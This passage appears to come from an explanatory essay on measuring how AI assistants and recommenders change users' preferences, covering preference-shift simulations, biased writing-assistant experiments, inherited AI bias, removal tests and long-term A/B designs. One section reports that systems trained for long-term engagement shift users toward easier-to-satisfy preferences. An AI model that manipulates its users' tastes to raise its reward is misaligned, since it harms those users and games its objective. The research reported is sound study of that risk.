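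An outage is like an extreme price rise: Kong and colleagues treat a product's temporary disappearance as a rise in its price to infinity, and cite a study by Levine and Seiler that used hurricanes to examine this case. An outage also shows what programmers write unaided, which can rule out reflexive acceptance of suggestions but not a taste that the assistant taught. However, an outage may make people trust the tool less, so if they accept fewer suggestions afterwards, the reason isn't necessarily a broken habit.

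A model change can move users from one style to another, but the new model usually stays in place, so nobody can tell whether users have changed or are just responding to different suggestions. A faulty update that the company withdraws after a week would be more useful. Suppose the update proposed nested conditions to some users, and a month after the withdrawal they accept 50% of suggested early returns, while similar users who never got the update accept 60%. The ten-point difference would estimate the effect of one week of different suggestions, though it would still combine expectation, habit and taste.

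Suggestions also vary by chance in normal use. A model like Cursor's Tab picks them at random according to their probabilities, so one programmer can get an early return while another with almost identical code gets nested conditions. A company that stores these probabilities could compare the two programmers' later choices, much as Kong and colleagues compare shoppers who faced different prices. A single suggestion will hardly change anyone, so the company would need a huge number of users, or users who happened to get long runs of one style. It could also randomise suggestions on purpose.

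### Predicting how a new system would change people

A company about to release a new model also wants to know how that model would change its users. Carroll and colleagues developed a method for predicting this in recommender systems, which repeatedly show a user a list of items and let the user pick one.

The first step is to train a neural network on past interactions to estimate a user's current preferences from what they have seen and chosen so far. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so a fixed rule converts it into a prediction of the user's next choice, which can be compared with the choice on record. The higher the estimated preference for an item, the higher the probability the rule assigns to the user choosing it.

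The estimates depend heavily on this rule. If people sometimes click the top item by reflex, a network that uses the rule will count those clicks as signs of liking. Carroll and colleagues say that estimating preferences seems too difficult without assuming a choice rule or something similar. They also acknowledge that, even with the rule, several different sets of preferences could produce the same choices. In their experiments, an extra assumption about the shape of the preferences was enough to get good estimates. The method therefore still faces the identification problem, and its results depend on assumptions that the choice record can only partly test.

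The next step is to simulate a different recommender. The new recommender shows a list, the network predicts what the user would choose, and the predicted choice is added to the user's history. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how preferences would develop. The forecast is most reliable if the original data came from a variety of recommenders, since the network has to predict reactions to lists unlike those it learned from.

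This approach can also be used for users whom an earlier system has already influenced. Carroll and colleagues train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, then simulate what would have happened if that user had started with a different recommender. This comes close to estimating a prior preference. However, the network does not recover the rest of the user's state of mind, such as what they expected the system to show them, which makes the simulated history less accurate.

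Carroll and colleagues then judge the predicted change against two baselines: the user's initial preferences and the "natural" ones that would develop with a random recommender. They ask how much the user would have valued the items picked under the new system if the user still had the baseline preferences. For the programmer, this would mean asking how much someone who had never used the assistant would like the early returns that the programmer now accepts. If the value is much lower, the system has changed the user's preferences a lot.

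Finally, they include these values in the training reward, so the system receives less reward for engagement that depends on having changed the user. The table shows total scores for three systems, each evaluated by the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
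| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored highest when judged by the preferences users ended up with and lowest when judged by the ones they started with. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss in engagement slight, but the score by current preferences fell by about 30%, which many companies would struggle to accept.

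All the users in these tests were simulated, which was partly unavoidable because checking the estimates requires knowing people's true preferences. For the table, Carroll and colleagues also gave the training and scoring software full knowledge of how those preferences changed.

When they relied on the trained network instead, it ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the one without a penalty. The network's estimates of the three scores added up to 7.17 for the unpenalised long-term system, whose true total was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised system, whose true total was 15.52. A company using such a network might therefore choose the better system but underestimate how bad the other one would be for its users.

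### The incentive to make users easier to satisfy

Carroll and colleagues argue that training for long-term engagement gives a system an incentive to change its users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. More content may be available for those preferences, or people who hold them may respond more strongly.

Suppose a programmer accepts 40% of suggested nested conditions and 20% of suggested early returns. After seeing 50 early returns, though, they would come to accept 70% of them, perhaps because the model writes them with fewer mistakes. Over 200 suggestions, the two styles earn

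```
nested conditions:   200 × 40%             =   80 acceptances
early returns:       50 × 20% + 150 × 70%  =  115 acceptances
```

A system that optimises only the next suggestion will offer nested conditions, since 40% is higher than 20%. A system that maximises the total reward will make suggestions that do worse at first, because changing the programmer raises the total. It doesn't need a concept of manipulation to do this.

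Carroll and colleagues' simulated users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, so a system could earn more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. They designed the simulation this way to make the incentive visible, and they note that real settings may not share this property. Their experiments show that a system can find and exploit such an opportunity, but not how often one exists.

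The reward for Cursor's Tab seems to cover only a short period, so an acceptance three months from now doesn't add to the reward for suggesting an early return today. This removes most of the direct incentive to change users, but it doesn't prevent the change. In the simulations, the system trained for immediate engagement pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one, though less strongly.

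### Preference amplification and Facebook's live experiment

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) shows how preferences can grow stronger without any long-term planning by the system. Its recommender describes each user and each item with a list of numbers and uses them to predict how likely the user is to enjoy the item. The model assumes that if the system predicts someone will like a kind of video, that person comes to like it slightly more than predicted, and if it predicts dislike, they come to like it slightly less than predicted. The system then adjusts its prediction to match, and the process repeats.

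Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process can stay unchanged only at a point where the user has no leanings. From any other starting point, the preferences the system records for the user get stronger at every step. The proof assumes that people drift in this way, so it can't show that they do.

They also ran a live experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. It involved people for whom more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week were probably borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For 37,000 of them, the company cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their normal value. Another 37,000 were a comparison group. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this content than the comparison group, and the first group's likes, comments and other interactions with content rose by up to 2%.

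Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that such echo chambers can create a negative experience and that reducing them can help. The experiment is good evidence that showing these people fewer borderline videos did not reduce their engagement. But it didn't measure whether anyone's preferences had changed before or during it. Users' preferences may have shifted towards the videos and then back, or users may never have liked them much and the recommender had misjudged them. Restoring the normal scores after three weeks would have provided some evidence about whether preferences had changed. If the treated group then watched less of the content than the comparison group when both were offered the same videos, the reduced exposure would have had a lasting effect.

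Measuring preferences before the exposure would also help. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) did this with simulated users in *Understanding or Manipulation*. The users scored every item, one at a time, before seeing any recommendations. Algorithms that got more clicks tended to get a smaller share of their clicks from items that users had initially favoured.

Some of this happened without any lasting change in taste. One algorithm made an item look better by placing it after similar but worse ones. An assistant that displayed several suggestions together could get more of them accepted in the same way.

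A company could ask real programmers who are new users to choose between finished versions of the same function before the assistant makes its first suggestion. Zhu and colleagues could have their simulated users score everything, but real people would tolerate only a few questions, so the company would have to guess which styles the assistant might later teach.

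## Laboratory experiments with suggestions given and then removed

Researchers in a laboratory choose what an assistant will suggest, so they know which tastes it might teach. They can give one group suggestions that lean one way, give another group none, and compare the two. They can also take the assistant away and see what people do without it.

### Suggestions that argue for one side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested continuations, which they could accept word by word with the Tab key. The researchers set the assistant to argue either for or against social media. People who wrote with the assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph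 agreeing with it, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to express its opinion in a survey afterwards.

When someone argued strongly against the assistant's side, the model tended to continue their argument, so the researchers had the software insert a hidden instruction just before the person's latest sentence to keep the assistant on its side. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction and probably suggest early returns more often to people who already write them. A match between someone's style and the suggestions they see may therefore come from the person rather than the assistant. Assigning the suggestions at random avoids this problem.

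Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended the design in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another got suggestions of about 24 words from the language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had prompted to favour such tests. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

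On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so something about writing alongside the suggestions mattered in addition to any new information.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the assistant leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. People's opinions moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, except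 in the control group, which showed no such shift.

About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Surveys that ask users where their tastes came from may therefore be unreliable. The researchers also warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

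Opinions reportedly shifted even among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. If so, a suggestion can influence someone who declines it, and our programmer might have been getting used to early returns even in the weeks when the log recorded mostly rejections. But this result is weaker than the main one. The assistant was assigned at random, but people chose whether to accept its suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group from the start. For example, people who already favoured standardised tests may have had plenty to write without help. Williams-Ceci also told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean only that the average counted them.

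It is also unclear how much people's beliefs changed, and for how long. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations. People may adjust the opinion they report to fit what they have just written, they may infer their opinion from what they wrote, or they may have one side's arguments fresher in mind. In the first case, the survey answer could change without much change in belief. In the third, the effect might fade as people forget the arguments. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they can't show whether an induced preference lasts.

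### An average effect and a single acceptance

These experiments are strong evidence that suggestions can change what people say they think, but the evidence is about group averages. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved by one point, or that one person in eight went from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved. Measuring opinions beforehand helps only somewhat, because people's answers to the same question also vary from month to month, so someone who went from 3 to 4 might have done so without the assistant.

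The same goes for acceptances. Suppose a company randomly assigns new users to an assistant that suggests early returns or to one that doesn't. Three months later, both groups see the same suggestions for early returns, and the first group accepts 60% of them while the second accepts 45%. If the earlier suggestions made nobody less willing to accept, then a quarter of the first group's acceptances (15 of every 60) happened only because of those earlier suggestions, and the rest would have happened anyway.

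The 60 acceptances look alike in the log, so the company can't pick out the 15 taught ones and discard them, or tell whether those 15 come from taste, expectation or habit. When it calculates the reward, it could instead count each of the 60 as three-quarters of an acceptance, which would be right on average.

### Taking the assistant away

Removing the assistant helps with that last problem, because without suggestions, neither a Tab reflex nor trust in the tool can affect what people do. If people who used the assistant still behave differently from people who never had it, the assistant must have had an effect that persisted after the suggestions stopped. The comparison group is essential because people also get tired and improve with practice during an experiment.

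In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had participants look at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decide whether the patient had a fictitious disease. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the other half a majority of light cells did. Some participants also saw each picture labeled with a diagnosis they believed came from an AI system. The label was right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

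In the first experiment, with 169 students, people who saw the labels got an average of 2.2 of these ten pictures wrong, compared with 0.7 for people who worked alone. The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 pictures that everyone judged without labels. People who had used the system got 35% of the misleading kind wrong while they had it and 18% wrong after losing it. People who never had it got 6% wrong in the first part and 5% in the second.

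In a third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the system. Those who started with the system got 37% of the misleading pictures wrong, and then 33% without it, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Those who started alone got only 7% wrong, but 37% once the labels appeared. Practising unaided first did not protect them, and neither did noticing that the system made mistakes, which 81% of all participants reported doing.

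The second and third experiments also included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These pictures have no right answer, so they are the part of the experiments most like a choice between nested conditions and early returns. In the second experiment, former users of the system classified an average of 2.9 of the five the way the system had classified the misleading pictures, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used it. In the third, the averages were 3.7 for former users and 2.7 for people who had not yet used it.

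Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had relied on the labels may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule for telling sick tissue from healthy. Errors caused by slow readjustment should decline over successive pictures, but errors stayed high in the third experiment. People's tendency to favor one answer on the evenly split pictures also points to a learned rule. But such a rule is a belief about which pictures show disease, not a preference. The results show that a system's influence can last at least a few minutes after the system is removed, but they don't show that a preference can last in the same way.

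### Answering before the suggestion appears

Researchers can also measure influence while the assistant stays on, by having people answer before they see what it proposes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. After answering, participants saw an AI system's response and could change their own. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the system called about 65% of them more sad.

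People changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the system disagreed. Those changes could be simple deference. Their first answers are better evidence of a learned habit, because they gave them before seeing the system's response to that set. Before using the system, the 50 participants called 49.9% of the sets more sad. Over 300 rounds with it, they called 56.3% more sad in their first answers, rising from 50.7% in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last. Another 50 people did the same task but saw responses from other humans, which leaned less towards sadness than the system's. This second group's first answers hardly changed.

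Glickman and Sharot's participants had to look at every set of faces and answer for themselves, so they never got out of practice, but their answers still drifted. This makes slow readjustment less likely as a general explanation.

People also learned from accurate suggestions. In another task, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. An algorithm that was always correct reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. One that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by only about two points. Relative to the effect each algorithm could have had, their influence was about equal, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

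To apply this method to code, an experimenter would ask our programmer to write the opening checks by hand before seeing the suggestion. If the programmer writes more early returns each month, the cause can't be a reflex of pressing Tab, because there is no suggestion yet to accept. But the programmer might write early returns only because the assistant's next suggestions then fit better. Removing the assistant would test for that.

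A third experiment by Glickman and Sharot did remove the source of influence. Participants repeatedly saw six people of different races and genders and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, some participants looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. This group chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last.

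### Why warnings helped in one task and not in another

In 2026, Vicente and Matute returned to the tissue pictures to test whether warnings reduce what people pick up from the system. In the first of three new experiments, with 175 students, they told one group that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a more general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives the share of misleading pictures that people got wrong. For the second experiment, this is an average over the two versions of the task.

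| Experiment | Group | With the system | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| First | Told that 80% were correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Told that 20% were wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Warning, but never had the system | 4% | 6% |

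The warned groups did better in all three experiments, but the evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker than it looks in the table. In the first experiment, the warned and unwarned groups differed significantly only while the system was on. In the third, the two groups didn't differ significantly after losing it. Vicente and Matute point out that only the unwarned group was still significantly worse than people who had never used the system. That is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the two groups, since the warned group's result could have narrowly missed significance. The second experiment is the best evidence that warnings work.

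Williams-Ceci and colleagues, by contrast, found that warnings made no difference. The most likely reason the results differ is that a warned person can check a tissue picture. The rule is to look for the majority colour, so someone who distrusts the label can look again. Someone writing about the death penalty has no similar way to find out which of their thoughts the assistant has influenced.

The evenly split pictures support this explanation. They also gave people nothing to check, and in the first two of the new experiments, warnings made no significant difference to how people classified them. In the second, warned people followed the system's lean 59% of the time and unwarned people 66%. Each person saw only five such pictures, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to, because warnings detectably helped only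 where there was a right answer.

The warnings also differed. "20% are wrong" gives people an idea of how often to disagree. Scientific American describes the warning in the writing experiments as one about possible misinformation. That might lead people to look for false statements, but an argument can sway someone without containing any.

The form of the influence may also matter, because a label above a picture is plainly somebody else's opinion, while an accepted suggestion becomes part of a person's own sentence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that argued openly. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on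 a scale from 0 to 4. After a strong message that the chatbot's training data favoured the opposing party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. A vaguer notice about biases that AI companies try to correct had significantly less effect.

Warnings can weaken influence on opinions, though most of the influence remained even with the strongest warning. The people who got that warning wrote more and argued back more. Arguing back is harder when a suggestion completes a sentence the user has started.

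No experiment varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Vicente and Matute note that warnings have failed in other tasks and that they can't be certain why. The pattern isn't encouraging for coding assistants, though. GitHub's card already includes a warning that suggestions may lean towards certain styles. A programmer can run a suggested function to see whether it works, but no test will show whether they would have preferred nested conditions.

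### Lost skill and lost effort

People may also behave differently after losing an assistant because they have become less able or less willing to do the work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people a chatbot that already had the solution to each problem and would provide it if they typed "answer?". After several problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more alone.

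In a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people in the analysis, those who had used the chatbot solved 76% of the final problems, and those who had always worked alone solved 89%. The chatbot users also skipped more problems, 8% compared with 1%. Payment didn't depend on the answers and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up. Even if the chatbot users could have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only seven points of the 13-point gap. The rest must come from problems they tried and got wrong.

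Two experiments with fractions gave similar results. In the first, former chatbot users solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 74%, but this probably overstates the difference. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people with a test taken before anyone had help. Among the 585 people left in the analysis, former chatbot users solved 71% and the control group 77%.

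In that experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the loss, although the groups had performed about equally on the first test.

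The removal test with fractions found a clear difference even though nobody's preferences had changed. The same could happen with code. If our programmer loses the assistant after three months and keeps writing early returns, they may have come to like the style, or they may be out of practice at matching up nested branches and want to avoid the trouble. A removal test could also miss a real change in preference. Someone who now prefers early returns but has only accepted them, never typed them, might go back to nesting out of habit. Asking the programmer to choose between two finished versions would help, since choosing takes little skill or effort.

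Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, found a similar loss in a task without right answers. Participants wrote an argumentative essay on whether cities should ban private cars from their centres or whether the working week should shrink to four days. One group had to use an AI system's text with minimal changes. A second had to submit its own position and outline before it could use the system, and then compare them with the system's output. A third wrote alone. Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote an essay on the other topic without AI.

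Raters who didn't know which group an essay came from scored its reasoning from 1 to 7. People who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than people who had never used AI, a small difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. People who had written their own position first did not score lower than those who had never used AI. The analysis covers 659 of the 900 people who started, partly because the researchers excluded 69 people in the group without AI who seemed to have used it secretly. The result held when the researchers estimated the missing scores for all 900.

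Answering first may not protect people from a system's influence, even if it is useful as a measurement. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after putting his own thoughts on paper. But people in the faces task had to answer first every time, and they still drifted towards the system's answers. Writing first may preserve the ability to reason without keeping people's conclusions independent. The people in the essay experiment also did much more work than those who copied, as Liu, Guo and colleagues emphasise, so the order of the steps may not explain the benefit.

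### After a week with ChatGPT

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for a week and tested them again about a month later. Every day the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and worked on a product problem, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and seventh days. On the five days between, 31 students had ChatGPT and 30 did not.

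The students with ChatGPT did much better while they had it. On the sixth day, their lists of uses scored 39.8 for novelty on average, compared with 14.8 for the control group. A day later, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers conclude that creativity returned to the ordinary level on the seventh day and was still there on day 30.

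That is roughly right, but 61 people are too few to rule out a small lasting benefit. A table in the paper shows two exceptions, both in favour of the former ChatGPT users. Their solutions to the product problem were rated more useful on day 7, and the uses they suggested were more novel on day 30.

The similarity of the ideas lasted better. To measure it, the researchers used a language model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts A and B is then

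```
similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)
```

where A · B multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the lengths of the lists as arrows. A value of 1 means that they point the same way. On the first day, ideas within the two groups were about equally similar, at 0.36 for the control group and 0.35 for the future ChatGPT users. On day 30, when nobody had used ChatGPT for the task in weeks, the figures were 0.33 and 0.39.

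The gap of 0.06 is small and comes from one task, thinking of uses for a sponge. It is also less certain than you would expect from the number of ideas, because the measure compares pairs of ideas, and pairs that involve the same person aren't independent. But this is the only one of these experiments that found something like a style a month after the help ended. Most of the quality the students gained from ChatGPT seems to have faded by then, but some of its influence on the kind of ideas they had seems to have remained.

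The equivalent for our programmer would be going back to their old speed and error rate while still writing early returns. But the students' similar ideas don't necessarily reflect shared preferences. The students may have remembered particular answers from ChatGPT, or learned a routine for thinking of uses, without preferring the results.

### What removal can and cannot establish

In an experiment with random assignment and a control group, removing the assistant can establish that it changed people in a way that persists without it. Removal can also show how much of the assistant's effect disappears immediately. In the second of the original tissue experiments, the system raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was on and by 13 afterwards, so more than half of its effect depended on its presence.

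Most of these experiments were short, which is a serious limit. The tissue experiments with warnings took participants about 14 minutes, and the fractions and reading experiments took about as long. Participants then took the test immediately, or within 20 minutes for the essays. An effect measured this soon may vanish by the next morning, while one too small to detect after 15 minutes might build up over three months of daily use. Only the ChatGPT study covered days and weeks, and it was the smallest.

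Most of the tasks also had right answers. This makes influence easy to measure, because a person who calls healthy tissue sick has made a mistake. It also makes the persistence look harmful, since the researchers built the mistake into the system. The accurate algorithm in the dots experiment changed people just as much, but for the better. The nurse practitioner at SickKids may have learned something equally useful from the model she oversaw.

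A bad habit of judgement, a useful lesson and a new taste would all look the same in a removal test, because each would leave a difference after the suggestions stop. Correct answers can tell them apart when people judge tissue pictures, but not when programmers choose whether to use early returns. A programmer who has learned that early returns prevent mistakes would keep writing them, and so would one who has merely grown used to them.

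A laboratory experiment could come closer to measuring taste by randomly assigning programmers an assistant that suggests early returns or one that suggests nested conditions, on tasks where both work equally well. After some weeks without any assistant, the programmers would choose between finished versions of functions they hadn't seen before. A difference between the groups could not come from a habit of pressing Tab, beliefs about the tool or lost typing skill, and would be hard to explain except by an induced preference or a belief about which style is better. Experiments so far have tested parts of this design separately, using opinions, pictures and lists of uses, but none has used code.

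## Experiments and test suggestions inside running products

A company with a running product can randomly assign people to different versions and, unlike most laboratory researchers, follow them for months. Google developed a careful way of doing this to study how people learn to notice or ignore advertisements.

### How Google measured ad blindness

People who keep seeing poor ads beside their search results become less likely to click on any ads, and people who see good ones become more likely to. Google's researchers call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness. An extra ad can earn money today but teach people to skip ads later, so Google wanted to measure the later effect too, and Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) presented a method for this in *Focus on the Long-Term*.

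In a long A/B test, researchers randomly assign each person to version A or version B and watch whether the gap between the groups grows. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that this wasn't good enough to measure what users had learned, because the gap also changes with the season and with other updates to the system. Even small changes of this kind can hide the learning, and the team found it basically impossible to correct for them with statistical models.

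After the A/B test ends, the researchers give both groups the same version for a while, which they call a *post-period*. Any gap that remains must come from what people saw during the test, since both groups now see the same thing. The researchers also run a similar period before the test to check that the groups started out alike.

With a post-period alone, researchers get no result until the test ends, often after several months. Google therefore added a group that was redrawn at random each day from a large pool of users who nearly always got version A. Users in this group got version B for that day only. Comparing them with people who had been using B since the start shows how much the long exposure has changed behaviour so far. Both groups see B on the same day, so seasons and updates affect them equally.

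Hohnhold and colleagues show the results for ten system changes that altered the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then settled, roughly along an exponential curve:

```
learning after time t = L × (1 − e^(−βt))
```

L is the total change in people over the long run, and β is how fast they approach it. The same β fitted all ten changes reasonably well, so the changes differed mainly in how far they moved people.

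The direction depended largely on the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked on before. The researchers also took this as a sign that the method measured real learning. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a browser stores, and people who keep a cookie for months may be unusual, but there is no obvious reason why that would make the direction depend on ad quality.

The findings led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have favoured more ads.

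### The same design for a coding assistant

Suppose the company behind our programmer's assistant releases a version that suggests more early returns. Three months later, the company compares three randomly chosen groups on the same day. The figures are invented.

| Group | Share of suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| Old version for three months, and still on it | 30% |
| Old version for three months, new version today | 33% |
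| New version for three months | 38% |

The top two groups have the same past but see different suggestions, so the three-point difference between them is the immediate effect of the new version. The bottom two groups see the same version but have different pasts, so the five-point difference between them is *user learning*, the change in behaviour caused by long exposure to one version of a product. An ordinary A/B test would show a gain of eight points, and the company might credit all of it to a better model.

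The five points measure what people learned from the new version beyond what they would have learned from the old one. If both versions encourage people to press Tab without reading, every group has that habit and its effect cancels out. A result of zero would therefore not show that acceptances reflect prior preferences. To get closer to measuring prior preferences, the company would need a group that used no assistant for three months and then used the new version for a day. These people would be out of practice with the tool, which would confound the comparison in another way.

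People may also react unusually on their first day with a new version. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which Microsoft's news page replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers think that people kept clicking because they expected the old result, then learned that the button had changed. Similarly, programmers might reject an unfamiliar kind of suggestion on the first day because it surprised them. Surprise wearing off would then account for some of the five points. Giving the one-day group a few days instead would reduce this problem, but the group would also start to learn.

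A more serious problem arises when an assistant adapts to each user. Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, show that Google's one-day comparison is biased when a system personalises what it shows. After three months, the new version would have adjusted to how each person responds to it, while the one-day users would arrive with records from the old version. Part of the five points could then come from the software's personalisation rather than from what users had learned. GitHub has explored this kind of personalisation for Copilot. Munro and colleagues propose experiments that also vary the personalisation. For instance, an assistant's maker could turn it off for a random half of each group.

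### What the five points contain

Even with a fixed assistant and perfect measurement, the five-point difference between groups would combine the effects of better judgement, habit and changed taste. Each can lead users to accept more suggestions, and the comparison counts only how many they accept, not why.

In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) analyses what happens to A/B tests when a language model's answers influence what people ask it next. In her example, two models each succeed with 90% of routine emails, but one succeeds with 70% of difficult emails and the other with 30%. The better model also writes more excellent routine emails, which encourages people to give it a difficult one. Because it gets more difficult emails, the better model succeeds 81% of the time over two rounds, while the worse model succeeds 87% of the time.

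With a coding assistant this could go either way. Suppose people accept 45% of suggestions for simple code and 15% for complicated code, however long they have used the new version. If 60% of the one-day group's suggestions are for simple code, the group accepts

```
0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 15% = 33%
```

If the three-month users have learned to pause for suggestions mainly in simple code, so that simple code makes up 77% of the suggestions they see, their rate is about 38%. The entire five-point difference would then come from when people ask for help, with no change in how they respond to a given suggestion. Reporting the rates for simple and complicated code separately, as Li recommends for such experiments, would reveal this, but only if the company has divided the work into the right categories.

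Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start, so dissatisfied users who leave can distort this comparison too. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses this as *survivorship bias*. Suppose the new version drives away a tenth of its users, who would have accepted only 15% of its suggestions. The users who stay would average 35%, but the average would have been 33% if nobody had left, so two of the five points would come from people leaving. The company can check for this by comparing how many people left each group and who they were.

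As in the laboratory, the result is an average and doesn't show which acceptances were due to long exposure. Hohnhold and colleagues note that they measured learning for whole groups, not individual users. The company could reduce the reward for every acceptance by 5/38, or about 13%, to remove the average effect of long exposure, but that would also lower the reward for suggestions that people had rightly learned to trust.

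### Predicting the long run from a short test

Three months is a long time to keep a version of an assistant unchanged, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same answer sooner. They have also looked for methods that need less engineering than Google's, which redraws a group every day. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) mentions that this daily redrawing can also make the product worse for users, because their version keeps changing.

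Sadeghi and colleagues use an ordinary A/B test and compare how much each group has changed since it began. If the new version's users went from 31% to 38%, while the old version's users went from 28% to 30%, user learning would be

```
(38 − 31) − (30 − 28) = 5 points
```

This subtracts anything that raised both groups equally. It assumes that the new version's three-point advantage on the first day would still be three points in the third month for people who had never used that version. Microsoft's researchers say large violations of this assumption are rare in practice. They seem more likely with an assistant whose model or surroundings change often, because an update can help one version more than the other.

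Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, get more information from a short test by using people's different start dates. On the tenth day, for example, some people have had the new version for nine days and others for two. The method combines the comparisons from all these groups, gives more weight to the more precise ones, fits an exponential curve, and reads off the level where it flattens out.

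To test this, the researchers took 14 days of click records from 41,768 users and added artificial effects of known size. The uncertainty range around their learning curve was half as wide as with Google's design. But their estimate of the long-term effect was only slightly better, with an average error of 0.13 compared with 0.15. The artificial effects followed exponential curves, so the test can't show how well the method works when learning follows a different kind of curve.

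Small errors in early measurements can greatly change this kind of extrapolation. Suppose user learning is 2 points after two weeks and 3.2 points after four. On an exponential curve, learning closes the same share of the remaining gap every two weeks, here 40%, so it would level off at 5 points. A second measurement of 3.0 would put the final level at 4 points, and one of 3.5 would put it at 8. Google's finding that different changes shared one learning rate helps, because a company that already knew the rate could extrapolate from a single early measurement.

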